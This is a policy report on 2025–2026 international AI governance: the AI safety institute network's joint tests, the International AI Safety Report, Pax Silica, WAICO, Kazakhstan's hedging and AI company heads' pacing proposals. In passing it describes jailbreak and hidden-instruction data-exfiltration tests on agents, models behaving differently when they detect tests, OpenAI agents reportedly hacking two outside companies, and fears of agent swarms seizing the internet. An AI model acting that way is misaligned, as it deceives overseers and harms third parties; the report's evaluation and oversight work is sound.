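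Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their next models from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this policy applied to every new frontier model. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

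### Who belongs to the evaluation network?

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after governments announced the plan in Seoul. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not separate members. Kenya, which had not signed, is the only African member.

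The United States chaired the network at first. After Donald Trump's return to office and the Paris summit, the network had no settled chair until at least July 2025, according to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute. In December, Britain became coordinator, and the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

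American politics offers a fuller explanation for the network's new name. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) treated the change as part of a wider pattern. Britain's institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Its parent agency, NIST, has also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its research consortium. No member has publicly said that Washington demanded the new name, but the Trump administration can support the word "measurement", and the United States stayed in the network.

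Members have found it easier to agree on good scientific practice than on disclosure. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they want evaluators to state a purpose before testing, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not yet settled how much information to share, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide for outside evaluators.

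China does not belong to the network. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese universities and research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the institutes. It is a loose association and cannot require Chinese developers to submit to tests. The network's members can still study many Chinese models because the developers publish the weights, the files that make the models work. But the members cannot see those models before release, and no Chinese institute shares its results with them as a fellow member.

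### What did the joint tests find?

The network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, mostly tested the institutes' own methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes put the same questions to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. On school arithmetic, the American team recorded 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams compared their code and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how much text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

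The same model scored 82.7 on a reading test when the American team ran it, 77.5 when Singapore's team did and 73.3 when Britain's did. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, and there was no error to correct. If a treaty required extra safeguards at a score of 80, the model would have needed them based on the American result but not the other two.

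The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well across languages. Singapore led it and tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages then checked its grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's, but does not identify which model was which.

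Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English. Jailbreaks were the most common weakness. The automated grader's results differed from human judgments on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, often because it accepted harmful advice that began with a warning. Local law could also make a question useless. One prompt tested whether the models would infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016.

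Britain led a separate part of the exercise, which tested hacking with more than 130,000 prompts. Because the institutes had agreed beforehand how to instruct the model, they spent less time reconciling their results than in the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but required the agent to read a file containing hidden instructions to send out private data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the better model and 23% for the other. The best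 results in the multilingual part of the second exercise, which tested only conversation, were about 99%.

An agent could fail these tests by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The AI graders did worse than before, disagreeing with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

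Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran hacking tests on two models with public weights. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and had little effect on the other's. Seah and colleagues say the affected model was Model E, but the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, says it was Model F. Both documents replace the models' names with letters, so an outsider cannot easily check which is right.

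Members also shared the work of the joint exercises unevenly, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Britain and Singapore helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada, which is much richer than Kenya, has no recorded model runs either, so money alone does not explain who ran models. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the paper identifies no fourth by October 2026.

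All three exercises were about testing methods, not whether a new frontier model was ready for release. The institutes learned from them to distrust a score reported without an explanation of how the testers obtained it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Test results cover particular models at particular times. The International AI Safety Report combines these results with academic research in a broad review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio leads the roughly 100 independent experts who write it, and Britain's institute provides the secretariat.

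Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The countries included the United States, China, Brazil, India and Kenya. Advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, so a government cannot remove a finding.

The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Its scope is narrower than that of the first, which covered subjects such as bias, copyright and environmental damage. The second edition concentrates on risks that emerge as the most capable models improve, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It also has more evidence about agents and about models that behave differently when they detect a test. This behavior affects every institute, because a model that behaves well only during tests will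 get better results than its normal behavior warrants. Bengio's team had published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly review was too slow to keep up with the subject.

The United States declined to back the second edition, although it had nominated an adviser for the first. China, Britain and the EU supported it. The refusal did not change the findings, but the United States, which has the most influence over frontier developers, can now say that it never accepted them.

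### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which safety problems researchers should work on first. They came from American and Chinese universities, AI safety institutes, and developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, appeared in May.

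The document divides the research into three areas. The first is assessing risk, such as by measuring a model's dangerous abilities and forecasting what it might do next. The second is building systems that behave as intended. The third is keeping control after release, through monitoring, shutdown methods and plans for when an AI system resists correction. According to the document, rivals can share some of this work because neither benefits when the other has an accident. For instance, a better way to detect a dangerous failure doesn't necessarily make anyone's model more powerful.

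Singapore could bring the two sides together partly because it has close relations with both the United States and China and does not compete with either to build the leading models. A major machine-learning conference was also taking place there that week, so many of the researchers already had a reason to come.

The participants agreed more easily because they spoke as individuals. The Consensus gives researchers a common agenda, but it does not commit governments to fund the work or companies to share data.

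### Does shared measurement prepare the ground for agreements?

Supporters of joint testing argue that governments cannot agree on a limit until they agree on how to measure it. The nine-point gap in the first exercise's reading test is good evidence for this. Without a common method, each side could choose settings that suited it and accuse the other of cheating.

Cooperation on detecting nuclear tests offers an encouraging precedent. In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, government scientists from East and West began working out how to detect underground explosions with a worldwide network of seismic stations. They held three large international trials between 1984 and 1995, and their work became the basis of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

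The scientists needed 20 years, however, and governments negotiated the treaty only after the Cold War ended. It still has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Seismologists also had an advantage over AI evaluators because they could record an explosion in another country without asking permission.

So far the AI institutes have improved their methods without bringing an agreement visibly closer. The 27 nations that promised shared risk thresholds in Seoul never produced them, even though the network was learning how to compare results. China's absence is a larger gap, because an agreement on frontier models would need both Washington and Beijing to trust the tests, and they have no joint record of testing to draw on. Shared measurement is easiest to defend as a way to make an agreement quicker to write and easier to check once governments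 want one. Some are already planning on that basis. The Paris Call's signatories intend to put non-sensitive results in a public repository, ABC Color reports, and Britain's institute is expected to propose international technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

### Can the institutes act on what they find?

An institute that relies on developers for access to their models has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. The company can decide which version to provide and how long the institute may test it, and a harsh public report might lead the company to offer less access next time. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need to be free from interference with their findings, and also able to repeat their tests and keep working over several years. A single round of access doesn't guarantee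 that they can repeat tests or continue their work.

Testers can partly avoid this problem by using models with public weights, because nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without access to closed frontier models could therefore learn roughly what they were capable of about half a year before. That is useful for preparing defences, but too late to influence the release of the closed models.

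Early access does not guarantee influence. Britain has no law that requires a developer to delay a model because of a bad test result. Ministers can warn banks and hospitals, press the company to fix the problem and tell their allies. The institute's tests showed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network, but Anthropic still decided who could use the model.

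## How do countries choose between American-led and Chinese-led groupings?

Few governments have an institute that can examine a frontier model before its release, and most are more concerned with getting chips, models and investment from abroad. The two largest suppliers, the United States and China, now each lead a grouping of partner countries. The American-led grouping, Pax Silica, deals with AI supply chains. The Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai, has a broader purpose. Kazakhstan signed up to both within three weeks in the summer of 2026. The United States has since suggested that its partners cannot take part in both.

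### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, an American technology think tank. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), in The National, reports that Argentina, India, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were among those that had joined by late June. The EU signed as a bloc, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives more secure chip supplies and new business for European companies as the reasons.

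The signatories agree to look for joint ventures and shared investments along the supply chain, from mines and power plants to chip factories and AI models. They also agree to protect sensitive technology from undue access or control by "countries of concern". The declaration does not name China, but Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says the initiative aims to reduce global dependence on China.

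Members of Pax Silica get better access to American officials, companies and investors, but no guaranteed quantity of chips or money. These officials, companies and investors met representatives of at least two dozen countries at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. Some Indian commentators expected more from membership. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Indian press played up the declaration's importance for semiconductors, and others described a club whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than chips.

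The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate text with 35 signatories, expresses a desire for an approach to AI "that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation", in the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Governments that sign it therefore take a position, though not a legally binding one, on how heavily they will regulate AI.

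Pax Silica's members worry about a hostile government cutting off the supply of a mineral or gaining control of a data centre, which has little to do with the dangers that the AI safety institutes work on. Neither text creates a way to test frontier models or report an incident. This fits the American position at the New Delhi summit, where officials offered partners "sovereign AI technologies" while rejecting global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

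Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. They also find its membership inconsistent. Neither Canada nor Mexico is a member, although both border the United States and mine minerals. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Canada attended the launch as a guest.

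### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. Brazil, Kenya, Serbia and South Africa also signed. No G7 or EU member signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

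Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed within weeks, signing on 30 or 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that there were 38 signatories by November. China also invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site that cites a report from Brussels.

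Pax Silica is based on a political declaration and WAICO on a treaty. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, examined the treaty article by article. The treaty gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, to expand cooperation in a "non-discriminatory" environment, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to deal with AI's risks together. It covers only civilian uses.

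Members can expect help with training and skills, a platform that matches countries needing AI systems with countries supplying them, and joint work on open-source models. They would also coordinate their technical standards and national rules. In return they pay an annual contribution. The scale follows that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency that sorts its members into classes, so a poor country would pay much less than China. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

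The agreement creates a secretariat and a council of all members. The council's quorum is two-thirds of its members. It tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can carry a decision. If all 38 signatories became members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes out of 26 would be enough. China would therefore have no formal veto, although it would be the host and by far the strongest AI developer among the members.

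Three ratifications bring the treaty into force. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site. Magliveras worries about the low threshold. If few others ratify, the organisation could begin work with only a handful of member states, despite having "World" in its name.

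WAICO has a larger formal role in safety than Pax Silica, because dealing with AI's risks is one of its four purposes. But the agreement doesn't set up an inspectorate or testing body, and neither of WAICO's two organs is responsible for examining Chinese developers' models. The council could create a technical body later. Magliveras thinks it might also adopt binding principles for AI, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. For now, the treaty is much more specific about sharing technology than about controlling it.

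### Why did Kazakhstan join both?

Kazakhstan's motive is mainly economic. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and its leaders have talked for decades about relying on it less. They now want AI to improve how the state runs and to become an export industry, according to RUSI's October 2026 article *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The country has had a ministry for AI since 2025. *Kazakhstan*, Kassenova's 2026 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the country a "lightweight" by the usual measures of power, but one with oil, uranium and a location that connects Europe, Russia and China.

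Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity statement in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 16 July he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a conference there the next day that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

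The American side supplies the hardware. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the wait for an American export licence delayed the first. Firebird, an American company that works with Nvidia, has signed framework agreements for a "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with plans for 100,000 AI chips and $10 billion of investment. RUSI reports that the minister hopes to have 186 megawatts running in 2027, less than a fifth of the one gigawatt eventually planned. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models also started from weights that Meta had published.

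Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, local officials told Business Standard. That figure covers every industry for one year, while the $10 billion is a plan for a single site, so comparing them does not show which country invests more in AI. China's influence may be greater than the AI projects suggest. ANKASAM, a Turkish think tank, argues that Chinese investment and infrastructure still dominate Central Asia's digital systems, and that the region's diplomatic efforts to balance outside powers have not yet given it a real mix of suppliers.

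WAICO offers Kazakhstan a vote on common rules, which the United States does not. Madiyev said that countries now compete for influence over international AI rules as well as for technology, talent and computing power. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and its Central Asia office.

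### Washington's warning

Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement that membership of competing initiatives could be incompatible with Pax Silica. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives*, officials had prepared the letter in June but not sent it, and it could still change.

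The State Department later took a similar position in public, telling Business Standard that a country would not count as a trusted partner if it was "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a rival vision of advanced AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other".

The warning most obviously affected Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) and RUSI describe it as the only known member of both groupings. The Astana Times also lists Qatar among WAICO's signatories, which, if correct, would make Qatar a second. Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement and wants closer cooperation with the United States, so the warning concerned it as well. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both criticized the warning, according to bne IntelliNews (2026).

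The State Department has not defined "substantively", so Kazakhstan could argue that a signature alone is not substantive, and it can delay ratification while it waits to see how Washington reacts. That argument would be much harder to make if Kazakhstan hosted WAICO's first meeting in Astana.

### Do regional bodies offer a third course?

Smaller states can also write common guidance with their neighbours. Australia's Lowy Institute has called this a "third path" in AI governance, according to an article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

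ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, published its voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, mostly for organisations that design or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and security, and explains how to apply them. For example, a company should assess how likely and how serious any harm from a system would be, and have a person make the final decision if both are high. A 2025 supplement deals with generative AI, including deepfakes, false answers and leaks of confidential data. The guidance covers testing and incident reporting, but it has no capability thresholds and does not bind member states. ASEAN leaders have also backed a regional AI safety network, which could give members a place to discuss more dangerous systems.

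The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is more about development. It calls for the union's 55 members to write national strategies, train people, build data centres, and use AI in fields such as farming and health care. Its plan runs from 2025 to 2030, with the early years set aside for drafting policy and raising money. The strategy also discusses harms, especially biased systems, lost jobs, disinformation and damage to African cultures. It recommends that governments regulate these risks, but they face no penalty if they don't. It sets no limits on frontier models.

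In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN to lead, each state to keep the right to regulate AI in its own way, and developing countries to have fair access to technology, including open-source models. The statement creates no legal duties. The leaders mentioned risks, but their main concern was that a few countries and companies would control AI and its profits.

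The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and Kazakhstan, takes a similar approach. In a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, its leaders encourage investment in AI projects and call for a balance between development and security.

ASEAN and the African Union are more independent of the two superpowers than BRICS is, since they include neither and BRICS includes China. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Brunei, Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam have signed the WAICO agreement, so countries from both groupings can share ASEAN's guidance. The other BRICS members would find it difficult to use the group to put pressure on Beijing. But BRICS is not simply a Chinese instrument, since two of its members, India and the United Arab Emirates, have joined Pax Silica.

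Regional rules can help a small regulator, which can copy guidance that its neighbours already use. A foreign company may also take one shared set of requirements more seriously than ten separate ones. The Global Times article, written by someone at a Chinese institute that studies the United States, supports regional cooperation but warns that very strict rules could become trade barriers. One large country could also dominate its region's rules. But no regional body can provide advanced chips, so members still have to deal with Washington or Beijing.

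### Should access come before safety rules?

For many developing countries, the most immediate problem with AI is that they have too little of it. ISSAI (2025), an AI research institute at Kazakhstan's Nazarbayev University, points out that models such as ChatGPT perform much worse in Kazakh, Thai or Urdu than in English and may not suit local cultures. A teacher in a Kazakh-speaking village gets little from a model that makes basic mistakes in Kazakh, even if its dangerous abilities have been carefully tested.

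Restrictions justified by security can also fall hardest on countries that pose little threat. In The Astana Times' *AI Could Enhance Kazakhstan’s Global Competitiveness, Yet Challenges Remain*, Madina Abdrakhmanova, a data scientist at the same institute, said, "I am concerned about too much regulation of certain equipment" used to develop AI. She said a country like Kazakhstan needs extra permission to buy some chips, while Elon Musk could buy 100,000 without restriction.

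Developing countries also have reason to suspect that safety rules would protect whoever is already ahead. A $20 million licence would hardly trouble a company worth hundreds of billions, but it could force a university laboratory in Almaty or Nairobi to close. China has been quick to appeal to countries with this concern. It has given grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research lab AidData cited by Business Standard.

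People in these countries will suffer from unsafe AI too, often with less protection. Criminals can already do serious damage to a smaller state without advanced AI. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and in 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after ransomware hit its finance ministry and other agencies. An AI agent that can break into a network by itself would make such attacks cheaper. The AI safety institutes' joint tests also found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, so speakers of languages that developers serve poorly may also get less protection.

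Leaders who want access know about these dangers. Tokayev has called for international cooperation on cybersecurity, deepfakes and digital fraud, and WAICO's purposes include safe and secure AI. Much of what a country needs for access also helps with safety. Engineers who can adapt a model to Kazakh can also check whether it gives harmful answers in Kazakh, and they need computing power for both.

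The aims of preventing misuse and widening access conflict over open-weight models. Kazakhstan built its national models from Meta's published weights rather than training one from scratch. A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models would make it harder for criminals to strip out their safeguards, but would also deny Kazakhstan a strong starting point for its next model. Developing countries are unlikely to accept such a rule without something in return, such as supervised access to the models or help with building their own. The BRICS statement calls for fair access to technology, including open-source models, but does not offer restrictions in exchange.

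### Does hedging give a country bargaining power?

Hedging means keeping useful relations with rival powers so that neither can dictate terms. "Everyone is hedging," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told Business Standard. "We don't want this binary choice." Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said of the two groupings, "We should be able to be part of both", though Indonesia has joined only WAICO so far.

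The policy seems to work for Kazakhstan. *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, a study by Kukeyeva, a professor at Al-Farabi Kazakh National University, argues that the country uses its place in many forums to win economic and political benefits while limiting its exposure to any one power. Kazakhstan obtained a large American data-centre project and closer cooperation with China in the same summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls countries courted by both sides "swing countries" and says the competition for them gives them power.

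But the United States could harm Kazakhstan more than Kazakhstan could harm it. Washington can hold up the chips for Ekibastuz with a licensing decision, and no other country could quickly supply equivalents in that quantity. China's most popular AI export, open models, is harder to withdraw because a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it. China would instead apply pressure through trade and investment, which matter a great deal to a country that shares a long border with it. Masalimova herself says Kazakhstan is in a "very precarious spot".

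Kazakhstan has bargaining power because it mines about 40% of the world's uranium and Washington sees it as a possible supplier of minerals for chips. Pushing it out of Pax Silica would bring it closer to China and work against the initiative's purpose, which may be one reason the letter remained a draft. Kazakhstan's minerals give it influence over contracts for minerals and data centres, but there is no sign that it has used them to ask either power for safer models.

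Choosing one side would not necessarily make a country safer. When the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the founding members of Pax Silica lost access too. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even Britain and Germany depend on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing" for advanced AI. If a loyal ally cannot be sure of its supply, Kazakhstan has less reason to give up its Chinese partners in return for promised American access.

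Hedging would be less risky if more countries did it openly. Washington could remove Kazakhstan from Pax Silica with fairly little harm to itself. Singapore, a founding member and a centre for American AI companies in Asia, would be much harder to expel, and it has said it is considering joining WAICO. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain already combines American chips with a platform built on a Chinese open model. If the State Department sent a letter threatening all of these countries at once, it would put much of Pax Silica's own supply chain at risk.

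## What part do companies, scientists and campaigners play?

Private companies supply a country's most advanced AI models whichever grouping it joins, and much of what its government knows about the models' dangers comes from those companies or from independent scientists. Company heads and scientists now meet presidents and ministers regularly. Their influence on what governments do is harder to show, because official texts rarely record who suggested a clause.

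### Why do companies take part?

A developer has the model, the results of its own tests and most of the people who understand them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The victims could see that they had been hacked, but OpenAI had the records of the test that led to it.

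A company can also act immediately. OpenAI paused its model training after the breach, whereas a government would have needed a law or an emergency order to require the pause.

Company heads who want the whole industry to slow down have their own reason to go to governments. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but a government can put all the developers in its country under the same rule. American competitors may also need official permission even to discuss a slowdown, since an agreement between them could break antitrust law.

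### What did the company heads ask for in 2026?

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the G7 in June for an international forum on AI. After the July breach, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, Axios reports. In September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a plan by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

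Amodei made the most detailed requests, and they changed during the year. In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the cooperation he wanted then was mainly an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies.

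By 12 September, Amodei also wanted agreements with autocracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He did not want to halt development, but thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

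His plan starts with outside evaluators, such as METR, working inside each frontier developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for its rivals. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

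Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with an American antitrust waiver to make this legal. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his starting points as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could come later. He considered a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be very hard to check.

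The speed limit would also be hard to verify. Amodei compared it to SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The policy specialist Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time about American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them:

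- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, not just at release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their release or further training.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
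- Models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety.

Anthropic adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company could drop them.

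Altman's forum would give other countries a place to discuss the risks but no power to stop a model. Amodei's law would give that power to American authorities, so other countries would benefit from the tests without having any say in them.

### Are companies writing their own rules?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, a problem known as regulatory capture. Sinha applies this to AI, reasoning that if models with certain abilities need a certificate, the companies that already have one are protected from new competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and a reputation for care could help the sale.

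Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, only partly answers this worry. A small laboratory would be exempt at first, but would face the cost just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Sinha points out that a regulator employs those supervisors, whereas a developer invites and contracts its own evaluators. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, notes that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says evaluators have not received full employee access, because developers have commercial secrets to protect.

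In reply, Sinha observes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and a company does not usually capture a government that is punishing it. The June export order, which took Anthropic's two newest models off the market, supports his point. Amodei's proposals would also expose Anthropic to rules it does not control. He wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits for harm. He also says nobody should rely solely on self-regulation by large technology companies.

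These replies are stronger for the second essay than for the first. Outside testers with the power to block a model could say no to Anthropic, but evaluators under contract to the company could only report on it. Excluding companies from the drafting would not solve the problem, because officials would then have to write technical rules without the people who know how the models work. A government can lower the risk by paying the testers itself and publishing what each company asked for.

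In the clearest reported case of companies changing policy in 2026, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) telephoned Trump in August and stopped a proposal for an industry self-regulator, according to Sinha. They argued that it would entrench the top three developers. Developers are also divided over open-weight models. Several signed a letter defending them in July, but Anthropic did not, Willison (2026) notes. Anthropic said that it had never sought a ban on such models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs.

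Countries outside the two superpowers also worry that measures aimed at China will hold them back. Amodei wants export controls and tighter security to widen America's lead over China. He thinks a wider lead would make Beijing more willing to negotiate. Sinha, writing from India, argues that every measure for slowing China also slows the countries behind it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

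Scientists have tried to influence China by persuasion. Sinha describes a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two powers in which the weaker side may speed up when the leader pauses. In the model, the weaker side stops responding this way if it decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not if it has fewer chips. Dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists could affect that judgment.

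The best-known of these track 2 dialogues began in October 2023. Two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, convened it with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the series. The project's own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes four meetings.

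| Meeting | Prominent participants | What they jointly stated |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Preventing unacceptable risks requires coordinated global action on research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield | Governments should prohibit systems that cross certain red lines |
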